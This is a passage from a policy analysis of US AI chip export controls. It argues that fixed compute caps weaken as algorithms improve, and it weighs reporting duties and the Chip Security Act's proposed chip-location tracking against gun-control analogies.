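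Even a small number of chips can be harmful in some settings. The bureau's controls on China since 2022 have rested on the view that China's military and intelligence services could benefit from small quantities. To prevent that, a ban or a licence for every chip makes more sense than any cap on how fast a buyer can acquire chips or how many it can hold.

### Why a fixed cap gets weaker

The Diffusion Rule capped computing power rather than the number of chips, so faster chips would not have weakened the cap. A buyer who switched to a chip twice as powerful could have bought only half as many. Gun limits have no such adjustment, but they hardly need one because pistols do not become twice as dangerous from one year to the next.

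Better algorithms are a harder problem because they let developers train equally capable models with less computing power. A cap that keeps a developer below a dangerous level of ability today may not do so in three years, even if nobody breaks it.

Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100s to train today, and one company buys its full 1,700 every year. The table shows how long the company would take to collect enough chips at different rates of improvement. The rates are assumptions, chosen to show how sensitive the result is to them.

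| Chips needed for the same model each year | Years until one company has enough |
|---|---|
| No change | 59, if no chip wears out |
| Half as many as the year before | 4 |
| A third as many | 3 |
| A sixth as many | 2 |

If the number of chips required halves every year, it falls to 6,250 after four years, by which time the company has 6,800. The cap offers lasting protection only in the first row, which is the least realistic. A limit on how many chips a company can hold has the same weakness. If set at 8,500 chips, it would work for three years in the second case and then fail.

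The government would have to lower the limit regularly to keep up, but the Diffusion Rule's allowance for approved data-centre companies was to rise eightfold by 2027. That suited the bureau's aim of keeping foreign clusters about one generation behind the leaders, whose own clusters were growing. It would not have suited the aim of stopping anyone from training a model above a certain level of ability. A falling limit would eventually restrict ordinary businesses and people with powerful home computers, so it can delay the spread of a given ability but probably can't prevent it permanently.

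### Reporting and tracking chips

A reporting duty would probably work better for chips than it does for guns, because officials would have far fewer reports to read than the 600,000 or more that ATF receives on handguns each year. The Diffusion Rule would have required notice of low-volume shipments of about 200 H100s or more. Even if companies had bought a million H100s a year in such shipments, the bureau would have received at most about 5,000 notices, few enough for its staff to look into each one.

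A report also takes an honest buyer little effort, whereas a cap makes him wait or apply for a licence. The November rule already lets American-owned companies in the five listed countries report instead of getting permission. But a report only records what the buyer said at the time. An intermediary who plans to send chips to China will give a plausible address, and may move the chips from there a week later.

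Supporters of the Chip Security Act want to check where chips are after the sale. The bill would require exported chips to have some means of showing whether anyone has diverted them, such as inspections, company statements or signals from the chip itself, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A House committee approved a version in March 2026. By mid-November it was one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the annual defence bill.

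The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said that Nvidia's own staff had told him privately that they could do the tracking. His account is second-hand, and Nvidia did not confirm it. Companies on both sides have a stake in the bill. According to Sputnik, three companies that wrote to congressional leaders in support of it develop location technology and said openly that they would benefit.

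Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the bill's reference to "periodic on-site audits" and objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment first. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound. Infrequent visits would also be a weakness, as they are in ATF's inspections of gun dealers. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement.

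A location signal from the chip would be quicker and harder to fake. It could alert officials to a diversion before the new owner finishes building a cluster, whereas ATF normally learns where a trafficked gun went only after police recover it. But the signal would show where a chip is, not who is using it. A chip could stay in its declared data centre in Singapore and pass every check while a developer in another country rented it by the hour.
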